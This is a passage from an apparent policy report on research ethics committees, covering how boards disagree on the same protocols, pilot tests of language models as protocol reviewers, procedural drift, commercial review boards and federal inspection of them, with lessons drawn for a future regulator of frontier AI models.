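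WHEAT comes much closer to ordinary review, because a researcher attended half the meetings, was available by telephone for the others and answered the committees' letters. At first one committee approved the trial, one refused it and ten asked for a written response. After the replies, eight of the ten approved it and two refused. Nine committees had objected to a sentence telling parents that taking part in research might bring benefits, and eight of them accepted a new wording. These exchanges resolved a good deal, but the committees still disagreed in principle about opt-out consent. All three that refused the trial thought such consent ethically invalid, and two of them considered it inappropriate for any randomised trial.

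By 2007 researchers in Europe and the United States had written 26 articles comparing boards' judgements of the same protocols, and only five reported that some boards had approved a protocol while others rejected it. All 26 reported that boards asked for different changes and clarifications, whether about consent, recruitment, risks and benefits, compensation or the science. In Britain the committees' verdicts grew more alike over more than 20 shared exercises, but the reasons in their minutes continued to vary widely. The trend in verdicts is hard to measure because each exercise used a different application and the Authority did not always run them in the same way.

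Boards may agree less than their matching verdicts suggest. Most of the 26 articles dealt with ordinary studies that nearly any board would eventually approve, and boards that approve almost everything will agree almost all the time. Two boards that both give a provisional verdict also count as agreeing, even if one wants a longer information sheet and the other a shorter one.

Boards disagree more about contentious applications, and a recent Australian test is the clearest case. McWhirter, Eckstein and Warren (2025), in *HREC Decision-Making and Data Sharing in Clinical Research*, sent committees a mock application to reuse individual patients' data from a 2018 clinical trial. In one version the patients had given broad consent to future research, and in the other the original study had not mentioned future research.

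Of the six committees that returned records for the broad-consent version, two approved the application, two required revisions and two rejected it. Of the 12 that considered the silent version, none approved it, ten required revisions and two rejected it. A larger share of committees rejected the version with patient consent, although consent should have made the decision easier. With so few committees, that difference may well be due to chance. Only 18 of the 188 committees that McWhirter and colleagues invited sent in their records. Committees that volunteer for a test are probably more confident than the rest, so the full range of answers could be wider.

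A body that approved frontier AI models would see few routine cases. Most would be more like WHEAT or the Australian data request, which raised new questions with no settled practice to follow, than like another review of a standard drug trial. Boards' high agreement on routine cases is therefore a poor guide to how predictable such a body would be.

### Which board was right

All these studies compare boards with one another, so they seldom show which board made the mistake. None of them followed participants to see whether the stricter boards' patients suffered less harm.

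If a proposal has one right answer, disagreement between boards shows the minimum number that got it wrong. For WHEAT, that is three of the 12 committees, whichever answer was right. For the six Australian committees in the broad-consent group, it is four, because no more than two gave the same answer. The true numbers could be higher, since boards that agree can all be wrong. None of these studies would reveal a danger that every board had missed.

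Measures of overlap have a related problem. Trace and Kolstoe's score measures how typical a committee is, so a committee would lose marks for raising a point that the others did not, whether that point concerned punctuation or a lethal drug interaction. Trace and Kolstoe suggest using the score to find outliers that may need training or mentoring, which seems reasonable only if somebody first checks that the outlier hadn't found a serious problem the others missed.

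In a few cases, an outside standard shows that boards or their chairs were wrong. Silverman's team could compare the consent forms with the list in the regulations. Green's team could say that the site that exempted their study had misapplied the rules. Shah's team found that the chairs' ratings sometimes contradicted the available data on how often a procedure causes harm. In the herbal medicine exercise, committees disagreed about what "storage" meant under Britain's Human Tissue Act, which is a question of law, so they can't all have been correct. Boards were sometimes too lax and sometimes too strict, so these mistakes don't support the idea that they are simply overcautious.

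None of these studies gave the same protocol to the same board twice. Such a test would be difficult because members would remember the application, but it would be the most relevant to a single AI regulator, which could be inconsistent only with its own decisions. Comparisons between boards can't show how inconsistent such a regulator would be.

### Whether boards ought to agree

Some questions may have no single right answer, and a split among boards on those questions isn't evidence of error. Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019), in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, argue that anyone who must regularly make complicated moral decisions faces a dilemma. They can follow something like an algorithm, which guarantees consistency but excludes many morally relevant considerations, or use discretion, which takes those considerations into account but produces inconsistent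 decisions.

Friesen and colleagues compare ethics review to criminal sentencing. A fixed table of penalties gives the same offence the same sentence every time, even if the offender stole to feed a child. A judge with discretion can be merciful in such a case, but another judge might not be. Friesen and colleagues conclude that ethics boards should keep their discretion, with safeguards to reduce the inconsistency.

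Some of the findings fit this argument well. Thoughtful people disagree on the moral question of whether parents must actively consent before a premature baby joins a trial of two common treatments. In the sleep box exercise, some committees saw including vulnerable young mothers as a problem, while others saw it as necessary to the research. A rule fixed in advance might well answer such questions badly.

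But the analogy with sentencing is weaker than it first appears. The best reason for giving judges discretion is that cases differ, and a judge can respond to facts that no sentencing table foresaw. In the same-protocol studies, the boards had the same facts, apart from local circumstances, but their members differed in values, knowledge or attention. Defenders of discretion can rightly reply that flexibility always brings some of this variation, but the variation is still a drawback.

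Much of the variation has nothing to do with morals. The 125 British committees wanted anything from one to 21 copies of the same protocol, and 23 American sites wanted irrelevant sections in a consent form. McWhirter and colleagues found that many committees did not expressly link their decisions to the legislation or to Australia's national ethics statement, even though they decide whether to waive consent under statute. Committees could defend their discretion more easily if they cited the rule that allows it.

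Angell and colleagues had made a similar distinction. They thought differences in moral judgement might be unavoidable or even desirable, but that the system should reduce differences due to irrationality, carelessness or conflicting interests. A follow-up, *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007), examined the 54 letters that the three committees had written. Informed consent was the most common issue, followed by the design and conduct of the science. Both involve a mix of rules and judgement. For example, a committee can be plainly wrong about whether a consent form mentions a risk, but reasonably unsure whether the form describes it clearly enough.

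Committees could give up on moral consistency and aim only to apply the written rules uniformly, which supporters call "code-consistency". Trace and Kolstoe agree that this is easier to achieve, but reply that research keeps raising problems that no written rule covers, so committees can't avoid ethical judgment by sticking to the code. This seems right, and more so for AI, where the rules are newer and the systems change faster than experimental drugs do.

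Inconsistency is also unfair to patients, because those in the same trial get different protection depending on which hospital they enter. Researchers who can't predict a decision may come to see review as a lottery and stop trying to learn from it. The variety in committees' responses would be more useful if somebody pooled their concerns. The 15 committees that considered the herbal medicine trial probably raised, between them, almost everything worth raising, but normally only one British committee reviews a proposal, so nobody hears the concerns the other 14 would have had. An AI regulator could get some of this benefit by asking several reviewers to work separately and combining their lists of concerns before anyone makes a decision.

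### Language models as reviewers

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, offer another way to make reviews more alike. Researchers have begun to have them review study protocols, though mostly in small pilots with models that newer ones have since replaced.

The most informative of these tests compared human reviewers with AI models. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, by Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, used a proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online. Two trained ethicists reviewed the proposal separately. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reviewed it five times each, with nearly the same instructions.

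One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, but they had only three in common: bias in the data, privacy, and the vulnerability of the children. All ten model reports included those three. Of the 12 issues the ethicists raised between them, ten appeared in at least one model report, though the models had ten attempts and each ethicist had one. Seven of the model reports also included data security, which neither ethicist had mentioned.

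The two issues that only the humans raised were the environmental impact of using AI in the study and whether the project counted as research on human subjects at all. An ethics board has to settle the second issue before anything else, because it determines whether the rules apply. None of the ten model reports addressed it, though all of them discussed whether the researchers could justify going without consent. The university's real board had already approved the project as exempt.

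Hey and colleagues found that each model was fairly consistent with itself. Every report listed six to nine issues, and five issues appeared in all five reports from the same model. The two models differed more systematically from each other, as bias in the choice of subjects came up in every GPT-4o report and in no Claude report. If one model reviewed every application, applicants would get similar treatment, but any gap in its reviews would recur, with no other board to notice it.

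The instructions matter as much as the model. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to extract information from Japanese research documents, ten times for each task. Both models reported the study design and the risks and benefits to participants accurately in all ten runs. GPT-4o was fully accurate on the study's objectives and background in eight runs, and GPT-4 in three.

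With ordinary prompts, GPT-4o listed between three and eight benefits to participants in the same protocol, including the protection of personal information and compensation for health risks. With customised instructions about where to look and what to extract, it listed exactly two benefits in all ten runs. This is a small-scale example of the dilemma that Friesen and colleagues describe. Fukataki and colleagues got uniform answers by narrowing the question, so the answers are only as good as the decision about what to leave out. They relied on a single assessor, did not compare the results with a human board's review and did not ask the models for ethical judgements.

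Other tests had similar results. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* had three models check the information sheets from six clinical trial applications against the Health Research Authority's standards, using 32 set questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate. *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI*, in ADA News, reports a test on ten case studies in which three AI platforms identified conflicts of interest, vulnerable participants and breaches of good clinical practice, though the investigators still wanted people to check the output. *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research* (2025) tested the much older ChatGPT 3.5. Its answers included sensible points about consent for people with dementia and the side effects of drugs, but no specific measures for participants' psychological welfare and little on wider ethical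 questions.

In February 2026, Britain's Animals in Science Committee wrote to the government about the opportunities and risks of using generative AI in licensing and ethical oversight (*Generative AI in animals in science*).

None of these tests compared a model's verdict with those of several boards on the same application, so there is no kappa between a model and a board to compare with Angell's 0.286. Agreement with boards would be a doubtful goal anyway, because boards agree so little with each other about reasons. A better test would use protocols with planted flaws, as Goldman and Katz did, and count how many each reviewer found. The WHEAT team published its committees' minutes in full, which would allow a direct comparison on one hard case, but a current model's training data may already include them.

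## What boards attend to: observation, interviews and records

Trace and Kolstoe found that minutes seldom show how a board reached its verdict. A few researchers have learned more by sitting in on meetings, recording them or questioning the people who run them. Their work is the best place to look for procedural drift because it shows what members spend their time on.

### Three boards, watched for a year

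The sociologist Laura Stark (2011), in *Behind Closed Doors*, combined a history of American research ethics with first-hand observation of board meetings. Six boards refused her unsolicited requests to record their meetings for a year. She then interviewed a national sample of board chairs, returned to those who had seemed keen to help research on boards, and gained access to three boards, as she told Inside Higher Ed. *Victims in Our Own Minds?* (2007), her earlier article on the fieldwork, says that the boards she studied in depth were among the better ones she had come across. She had avoided a few whose judgement made her uneasy, so her account is probably more favourable than one of average boards would be.

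The three boards had no contact with each other, yet reached decisions in much the same way. Members argued from their own fields of expertise and nearly always voted unanimously, and the sharpest dissent Stark saw was an abstention. She thinks the agreement was genuine, since members tended to arrive with different views and leave with the same one. If so, the decisions depend heavily on who counts as the expert and who argues well. Stark told Rubenstein (2012), in *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations*, that boards approve a study with modifications about 95 per cent of the time and seldom approve or reject one outright.

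Boards reasoned from their own past cases. Stark calls the resulting rules of thumb "local precedents", and they help a board keep its own decisions consistent even when they differ from those of other boards. This is a likely reason for the disagreements in the same-protocol studies. Stark also gave 18 boards the same hypothetical study, which tested whether companies screen ex-convicts by race, and their responses varied widely. A single AI regulator would build up precedents too. These might keep its decisions consistent, but it would set the earliest ones when it had the least experience.

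Members also judged the researcher. On one board, a psychologist defended an investigator whose recruitment plan stretched the rules, telling colleagues that "she's very conscientious". The chair accepted that the board might have to admit a mistake to the government and get its "hand slapped". On another occasion, an applicant's misuse of the word "principal" annoyed a member. According to Stark, members take small errors as a sign of whether a researcher might make larger ones, such as giving someone the wrong dose. She leaves open whether that is a good test.

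When a board judges the people applying, it favors those it already trusts. *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* reports interviews in which board leaders counted knowledge of researchers' track records and reputations among the advantages of local review. An approval body for frontier models would deal repeatedly with the same few companies, so it would soon form similar impressions of them.

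Stark saw the most fruitful reviews at universities that got more people talking to each other, for example by asking researchers to attend. Some boards recruited their critics. A statistician who joined one such board to "set these people straight" came to think that both sides had something to learn.

### The criteria that boards skip

Watching three boards can't show how often boards in general cover what the law requires them to consider. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, recorded 20 meetings at 10 leading academic medical centres between November 2006 and July 2009. They transcribed the reviews of 104 applications and coded them against seven criteria from the federal regulations. For each relevant criterion, they checked whether the application dealt with it adequately and, if not, whether anyone at the meeting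 raised it.

| Criterion | Applications with a gap | Gaps the board never mentioned | Share of gaps missed | Share of all 104 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping risks low | 82 | 17 | 21% | 16% |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 52 | 57% | 50% |
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 | 60% | 30% |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 | 54% | 31% |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 | 25% | 13% |
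| Protecting vulnerable participants | 55 | 7 | 13% | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. In half of the reviews, neither the application nor the meeting dealt properly with whether the study's benefits justified its risks. But boards discussed consent, the seventh criterion, in 102 of the 104 reviews, and in 92 they raised questions about it or asked for changes. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* reports that other studies have found the same emphasis on consent.

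In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz said that boards often took a study's benefit for granted because they assumed research is a good thing. Some applications excluded all vulnerable people from a study without explanation, and boards often accepted this. Stark doubts that boards can literally weigh risks against benefits, because the two have no common unit.

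To judge a study's benefit, a board also needs some idea of whether the study can answer its question, and the board's written guidance may give it little help. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) searched the board manuals, checklists and templates of 35 non-profit institutions for keywords. Nearly all the institutions mentioned study design and risk, but only 53 per cent mentioned a way of reducing bias, such as keeping patients unaware of which treatment they are getting. Only 10 per cent mentioned confounders, which are other differences between the groups that could explain a result. The test was generous, because a single mention earned full credit. But it covered written guidance, not decisions, and some institutions have a separate committee to review the science.

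A board that doesn't discuss a criterion hasn't necessarily neglected it. Members may have read the application beforehand and been satisfied, or staff may have settled the point with the researcher. Lidz's team interviewed staff about this but held that the committee itself should assess the criteria. Lidz called the discussions thoughtful and serious, though incomplete, and suggested that the chair keep a checklist. He would also let staff handle some routine matters under supervision, to leave the board more time for risk. A checklist would get each criterion mentioned, but a hurried board could complete it without considering the criteria more carefully.

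Recordings of board meetings can show that nobody asked how researchers would watch for early signs of danger in a drug trial, but not whether asking would have made the patients safer. Finding that out would require comparing what happened to participants under different decisions, which Lidz's team didn't set out to do.

Researchers can also observe only the boards that agree to take part. For *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs*, Klitzman et al. invited boards that act as the sole reviewer for multi-site studies. Nine of the 11 academic boards took part in some way, but only seven of the 30 commercial ones did, and the four largest commercial boards all refused. In IRB Advisor's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions*, Klitzman said there was no evidence that any board was doing a poor job, but also no data on how they made decisions.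 The observational evidence is therefore mostly about boards at universities and medical centres.

### How board leaders see their own power

For *The Ethics Police?* (2011), Klitzman interviewed 46 people from 34 institutions by telephone, for two hours each. He approached every fourth institution on a list of the 240 that received the most funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Thirty-nine of the 46 were chairs, directors or administrators.

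Many of them said they had little power because they were just following the regulations. Klitzman argues that boards must have some discretion, since they read the same regulations differently. He suggests the differences come less from local values than from a board's history, such as whether federal officials had audited it or shut it down, and from whether its chair was "nitpicky" or "user-friendly".

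Consent came up here too. When asked about the board's power, one member was amazed at how many consent forms the board sent back. A chair said the website now had a consent form template and researchers "just have to fill things out".

One interviewee said that some academics had learned to avoid studying vulnerable groups, so nobody could, for example, observe bullying in a schoolyard. This is only one remark, but it describes a kind of deterrence that boards' records don't show. Klitzman didn't observe board meetings or interview the researchers whose studies they review, so his study is good evidence of how boards see themselves but weaker evidence of what they do.

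### From scandal to paperwork

*Regulating Human Research*, by another sociologist, Sarah Babb, gives the fullest account of procedural drift. Until the late 1990s, a typical board had an academic chair, usually unpaid, and one clerical assistant. The volunteers took ethics seriously but often gave little attention to the exact wording of the regulations. After a new round of research scandals, federal regulators looked at boards more closely and disciplined several prominent institutions, without fully defining what compliance required.

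Universities and hospitals with a lot of federal money had the most to lose, so they adopted the strictest reading of the rules and hired skilled staff to apply it. By 2007, more than half of the respondents to a survey of people in the field said their office had at least three full-time staff. These employees took over many decisions, such as which studies were exempt and how researchers should change an application before the board saw it. Staff approved Babb's own project as exempt without sending it to a committee, and she based her consent form on their template.

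Much of the new work went into records. Babb's explanation begins with the National Research Act, which doesn't give participants a right to sue, so institutions rarely learn from the courts what compliance means. They answer to federal auditors instead. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) had 22 employees when Babb visited, and it can't set ethical precedents. Its auditors therefore mainly check procedure, such as whether a properly constituted board considered the required criteria and followed its own policies. Institutions must be able to prove this for every decision. An audit is unlikely, but missing records could cause serious trouble, so the board's office documents everything. Accreditation also encourages record-keeping, since Klitzman says that accreditors read the minutes and don't look at how boards evaluate risk.

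By the mid-2000s, this had become an obstacle to medical research, and institutions wanted faster reviews. Offices responded by standardizing their procedures, which moved still more decisions from academics to staff. One unintended result Babb lists is "goal displacement", a sociological term for when people start to treat the means as the end.

Babb interviewed more than 50 people, mostly current or former board administrators, and explains convincingly why the offices grew. It is harder to say whether boards became worse at judging risk. Lidz's recordings all date from after the crackdown, so they can't show a decline without similar recordings from the early 1990s for comparison.

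These findings fit the theory only in part. Boards gave most of their attention to consent, which produces a document that an inspector can easily check. But a board that cared only about passing an audit would mention every criterion on the legal list, and these boards often skipped several. They also raised the question of keeping risks low in 65 of the 82 cases where the application had left a gap. Interest in consent is also older than the crackdown. Stark found that NIH lawyers in the 1960s already thought the rules should protect people's right to decide for themselves as much as their safety.

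Babb's mechanism depends on an overseer too small to examine decisions and unable to settle what the rules mean. She observes that offices of this kind are weaker or absent in countries where a more capable government agency gives clear instructions, and she cites Britain as an example of the benefits of central control. A national AI regulator that decided cases itself could avoid part of the problem. If it relied instead on AI companies' internal review records, the companies would have the same reasons American universities had to build up paperwork.

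### What federal letters complain about

The FDA's letters to boards are mainly about procedure, as we would expect if auditors mainly check procedure. *Review warning letters to prepare for audits* reports that the agency sent boards 52 warning letters between January 1997 and July 2004, and that 50 of them cited a failure to have or follow adequate written procedures. Poor documentation was the second most common problem. GAO read the FDA's letters from inspections between 2010 and 2021 and found that inadequate minutes and missing written procedures were still the most common theme. According to the FDA, 17 of 96 inspections in the 2024 fiscal year led to written observations. Three of the four themes in those observations concerned records, with faults such as vote counts that didn't match the attendance.

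Some of these faults matter more than they seem to. One of the missing procedures was for promptly reporting unexpected problems that put people at risk. Without it, a board might be slow to learn that a drug was hurting patients.

Weil, Rooney and colleagues (2010), several of whom worked for OHRP, analysed 235 of the office's letters from August 2002 to August 2007 in *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters*. The letters contained 762 citations, of which 34 per cent concerned consent, 20 per cent the initial review of protocols and 15 per cent written procedures. Only 4 per cent concerned board records, and just 12 citations were for inadequate minutes. Almost two thirds of the citations about initial review were for boards failing to apply the legal criteria for approval, such as keeping risks low, up from about a third in the letters from 1998 to 2002.

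The earlier letters date from the crackdown. *Common compliance problems* (2004) reports that 1,014 of their 1,120 citations were related to the boards. OHRP cited 55 per cent of the institutions over written procedures in the earlier period and 20 per cent in the later one. Yet the number of such citations rose from 88 to 113, so a smaller group of institutions must have received several each. Neither set of letters is a random sample, since most followed a complaint or some other sign of trouble.

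Complaints about consent forms can also be serious. GAO describes a trial at 22 American sites between 2004 and 2009, in which doctors kept premature babies at either a higher or a lower oxygen level, both within professional guidelines. Babies at the lower level developed a blinding eye disease less often, but significantly more of them died. OHRP concluded in 2013 that the consent documents approved by the lead site's board had failed to describe these foreseeable risks to parents. That finding doesn't settle whether the board should have allowed the trial.

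### Longer consent forms

Because boards pay so much attention to consent, consent forms are a natural place to look for the effects of drift. *The Evolution of Consent Forms for Research* covers 25 years of forms from 215 studies by one department of a large academic centre. According to the Hastings Center's *Consent Forms for Research* (2010), more than 54 per cent of the early forms, which went back to 1978, described the risks differently from the study's protocol. Later forms were more accurate but longer.

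Consent forms have become easier to read, at least sentence by sentence. In *True simplicity remains elusive for IC forms*, the bioethicist Nancy Kass says that forms for HIV trials averaged a ninth-grade reading level, suitable for a pupil aged about 14 or 15. Studies from 10 to 20 years earlier had found forms at the level of graduate school. But the median form for adults was 27 pages long, and Kass doubted that anyone would absorb so much. Federal pressure may have helped with the wording, since 16 per cent of OHRP's citations about consent in 2002–07 were for complex language.

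The consent forms for four large COVID-19 vaccine trials were similarly difficult to read and averaged 8,333 words. *Assessment of Length and Readability of Informed Consent Documents* estimates that an adult reading at an average speed would need 35 minutes to read one. On average, the forms spent 1,074 words on risks and 1,866 on privacy. A proposed alternative covered the whole subject in 2,960 words.

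Boards aren't solely to blame for this. Companies draft the forms for their own trials, and privacy law requires some of the wording. Some of the extra length may also account for the greater accuracy. Length is therefore a rough measure of drift, though it is hard to see how a volunteer benefits from a form that gives more space to data protection than to the risks of the vaccine.

### Review of low-risk social research

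Stark's history shows that federal rules on ethics review covered social science from the start, though critics often say that medical ethics boards intruded on it later. The surgeon general's 1966 policy set up review boards for federally funded research, and a memo that December confirmed that the policy included the behavioural and social sciences. In 1965, Congress had held hearings on invasion of privacy. Campaigners were also attacking psychological tests as a hidden source of discrimination, because people with a white middle-class upbringing tended to score better. Few of these complaints involved physical injury.

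After the crackdown, institutions began to read the existing rules more broadly. Babb says that their cautious interpretations brought unfunded projects and studies that the regulations exempted into a review system designed for experiments. In *Research on Human Subjects* (2006), the American Association of University Professors objected to applying the rules to methods that posed no serious risk of harm. This expansion is the best evidence that drift widened the boards' work as well as changing it, because it came without any new legal requirement.

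The pressure later eased somewhat. Babb describes a movement among research administrators for a more flexible approach, which brought relief to some sociologists and anthropologists. Weil and colleagues report a related change in an informal sample of institutions. Under an older form of agreement, more than 90 per cent had promised the government that they would apply the federal rules to all their research, whoever paid for it, but only about 74 per cent did so under its replacement. This shows a retreat from federal jurisdiction but not necessarily from review, since an institution that drops the promise can still review everything.

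### The case for records, and the 2018 reform

Defenders of record-keeping make the good basic argument that nobody can hold a board to account for an unrecorded decision. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* argues that judging a board's decisions requires a comprehensive record of its activities. It also concedes that an attendance list doesn't show whether everyone had a say, and suggests reviewing minutes or recordings and surveying members.

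This is a stronger argument for recording a board's reasons than for recording attendance and votes. Klitzman proposes that boards publish examples of their concerns about past protocols, with identifying details removed. Researchers could then learn a board's local precedents before applying, and outsiders could criticise those precedents.

The revised Common Rule sought to reduce the burden of review by exempting more studies and requiring less yearly re-review. It also created new categories of research that need no review, according to *Getting Interdisciplinary Teams into the Field*. The current regulation no longer counts oral history or journalism as research, a change Stark suggested in 2012.

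Fewer studies should therefore need a board's attention, but the office may not have less work, because someone still has to decide which studies are exempt. AAHRPP's figures for 2021 cover a single year, so they can't show whether the total workload had fallen. Babb judges that the revision made some significant changes but kept the system's basic logic, in which the government delegates the work to local offices. Those offices also have reason to document exemptions, because OHRP has cited institutions for applying them wrongly.

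## Who pays the reviewers and who checks them

The offices Babb studied work for the universities and hospitals whose research they help oversee. Independent boards work for the drug companies and other clients who pay their fees. Both depend on research going ahead for their income, which gives them a reason to approve studies even though they fear blame.

### Two conflicts of interest

Universities gain grants, company payments and prestige from research on people, so a university's ethics board reviews projects that its employer wants to succeed. The university may also hold shares in the company sponsoring a trial, or accept gifts from it.

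An independent board reviews trials for paying customers rather than for colleagues, so a company that finds the board too strict or too slow can take its next trial to a competitor. GAO lists two further conflicts of interest. The firm that runs the board may sell the same client other services, such as advice on designing the trial, and the firm's investors may own part of the company whose product the board is reviewing.

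American rules bar individual members from reviewing studies in which they have an interest, but don't require boards to manage the organisation's own conflicts. Ten of the 11 board operators that GAO questioned had written some policy of their own on such conflicts. Five of the six independent operators kept people who run the business off their boards, and four of the five universities and other institutions excluded people who raise research money. Some experts told GAO there was no evidence that such precautions lead to more ethical decisions.

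Members don't always obey even the rule about individual conflicts. GAO cites a 2015 study by Eric Campbell and colleagues, who surveyed board members at academic institutions. Among those who said they had conflicts, 20 per cent did not always disclose them to the board, 32 per cent did not always leave the room, and 25 per cent had voted on the study concerned. Disclosure had improved since a 2005 survey, in which 45 per cent said they did not always disclose conflicts. People tend to under-report their own rule-breaking, so the true figures may be higher.

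### How independent boards took half the market

Angela Bowen, an endocrinologist in Olympia, Washington, founded the first independent board, according to a 2025 New York Times investigation, *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research*. She recruited local doctors, lawyers and other experts and charged for each review. Demand grew after 1981, when the FDA began to require review of trials outside institutions, such as those run by doctors in private practice, who had no board of their own. Drug companies' spending on trials then grew faster than the government's.

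From 2009, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) made clear that a hospital using an outside board would not be liable for that board's breaches of the Common Rule. Two experts and three board operators told GAO that this made institutions more willing to send reviews to outside boards. A hospital can still be blamed for a review it keeps in-house, so fear of blame may have helped the independent boards grow.

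GAO measured independent boards' share of the market from forms that researchers file when they test drugs under an FDA investigational application, which companies need before testing an experimental drug on people. Independent boards reviewed 25 per cent of this research in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021, while university boards' share fell from 56 to 42 per cent. Submitting the forms to the FDA is voluntary, and they don't cover medical devices. FDA officials also warned that the pandemic had held back research at universities and hospitals in 2020 and 2021. The increase seems to have lasted, though. GAO summarises an FDA assessment of the agency's inspections in fiscal 2023 and 2024, which again put the independent boards' share of FDA-regulated research at about half.

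Very few firms run independent boards, which made up 2 per cent of American boards in April 2021. The register then listed 31 organisations as running them, but GAO estimated that only 19 were still doing so when it checked. Two firms, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92 per cent of the drug research that independent boards reviewed in 2021. This was about 44 per cent of all the drug research in GAO's data, which also includes research reviewed by universities and hospitals.

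Both firms grew by buying competitors. WCG began in 2012 when Bowen's old company, Western, merged with another board, Copernicus, and it has since bought four more. Advarra began in 2017 when two boards merged. Those boards had already bought six others, and Advarra has since added three.

Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, paid for much of this. According to Morgan Lewis (2019), the law firm that advised WCG, Leonard Green & Partners led a refinancing of WCG in November 2019, together with WCG's existing owner, Arsenal Capital Partners, and Novo Holdings, the parent of the drug company Novo Nordisk. In June 2022 Blackstone and CPP Investments announced that they were taking a majority stake in Advarra. Axios (2022) put the price at around $5 billion.

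The New York Times found that WCG has bought 31 firms that provide services such as recruiting volunteers, planning studies and training investigators, and that it earns more from helping companies run trials than from reviewing them. When it announced a later purchase, WCG advertised a single platform covering trial design, enrolment, ethical review and contracts.

### The case for independent boards

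Independent boards are usually faster than university boards, which is the main reason companies use them. Many meet every week or several times a week. They can also afford to pay their members and hire full-time staff. One expert told GAO the boards with private equity money had well-trained staff whose reviews people trusted. Two board operators without such backing said these firms had also paid for training that benefited the whole field.

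An independent board also avoids the conflict of interest a university board has. Its members are less likely to approve a plan too easily because the researcher is a colleague.

AAHRPP accredits all the major independent boards but only about 200 American organisations in total. Accreditation shows that a board has sensible policies and that its staff know them, but officials at the FDA and OHRP told GAO there was no evidence that it improves a board's quality. It also provides little evidence about whether a board can refuse an important client.

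In GAO's sample, only two of the six independent boards routinely visited research sites to check on studies after approval, compared with four of the five institutions that ran boards. Two of the independent boards said they expected sponsors to oversee the sites and report any breaches, which leaves the paying client to report problems with its own trial. But the institutions didn't make routine visits when they reviewed research for somebody else, so distance from the site may explain the difference better than the profit motive does.

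### An invented device and an invented board

In 2009 GAO tested three independent boards with a fake study. Its investigators made up a medical device and wrote a protocol for testing it on people. One board, Coast IRB, approved the study. It then agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or allow new participants into those it already oversaw, and it later closed.

The investigators also invented an ethics board and registered it with OHRP. Health department officials said they did not check whether registrations were true, lacked the staff to do so and did not think it worthwhile. OHRP later added a notice to its website warning that registration does not show whether a board is competent.

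GAO's test showed that an applicant could invent a product and get permission to test it on people. The test included only three boards, too few to estimate how often independent boards would approve a bogus study. None were university boards, so the result can't show that independent boards are worse. Coast might have approved the study because it wanted the fee, or because its members believed the applicant's documents. Most boards rely on such documents, so a university board could have believed them too.

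### What inspectors found

Federal inspectors are supposed to catch boards like Coast. GAO counted every inspection the two overseers completed from fiscal year 2010 through 2021.

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | 133 | 7 |
| Share inspected each year | About 13% of organisations | Under 1% of boards |
| Inspections "for cause", such as after a complaint | 8% | 67% |
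| Inspectors on each visit | One or more | 8 to 10 |
| Studies examined on each visit | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |

OHRP's inspections are more thorough, and its staff sit in on one or two board meetings. But at seven inspections a year, the office would need more than two centuries to visit all 1,641 organisations under its authority.

The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 68 inspections, or 4 per cent. The rate was 7 per cent for independent boards and 10 per cent for what GAO calls private boards, which belong to research foundations and to businesses that don't provide medical care. The FDA then restricted eight boards, for example by stopping them from approving new studies. OHRP found breaches of the rules in 42 per cent of its inspections but didn't restrict any board or institution. That figure isn't comparable with the FDA's 4 per cent, because it includes minor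 breaches and most of OHRP's inspections followed an allegation.

The higher rate for independent boards is weak evidence that their reviews are worse. The FDA favours busy boards and those with earlier problems when it chooses which to inspect. The rate also covers small independent boards that have since closed or merged, so it may not describe WCG and Advarra. The FDA's letters to boards are mainly about procedure. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a policy brief from a philanthropic organisation, points out that a board could pass an inspection while approving studies that put patients at unreasonable risk.

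Inspectors have also had trouble identifying the boards most important to inspect. Both agencies give weight to how much research a board reviews, but they rely on the boards' own figures. GAO found 96 organisations that had entered identical figures for each of their boards. One organisation with eight boards had reported its combined protocol total for each of them.

OHRP completed its first routine inspection of an independent board only in 2022, and found breaches of the rules. Its officials said that until 2018 they had been unsure of their authority over such boards. Independent boards made up less than 5 per cent of the boards the FDA chose to inspect in fiscal 2023 and 2024, although they were reviewing about half the research. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 inspections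 a year, about three times as many as the FDA carries out.

### Federal oversight since 2025

OHRP had 22 employees when Babb visited. Steinbrook (2025), in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the campaign group Public Citizen, reports that cuts by the Trump administration in the spring of 2025 left it with about 10, compared with about 40 for a full staff. HHS also ended its advisory committee of outside experts on protecting research participants, effective 31 March.

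In July the department dismissed the office's director, Molly Klote. She had wanted to loosen some rules and to test others for the first time (Defino, 2025, *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*). NIH had also verbally agreed to pay for routine audits of the research it funds at outside institutions, but the plan stopped when the official who had agreed to it retired.

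In a later summary, PureSource News said the office had gone about a year without directors for its policy, compliance and education divisions. The health department replied that the office "remains fully engaged and capable". OHRP's *DCO Activity Data*, updated in January 2026, allow a partial check of that claim. The table converts the data's fiscal quarters to calendar months.

| Quarter | Incident reports from institutions | Complaints | Active cases |
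|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 268 | 21 | 11 |
| October–December 2024 | 236 | 25 | 10 |
| January–March 2025 | 253 | 28 | 5 |
| April–June 2025 | 266 | 35 | 2 |
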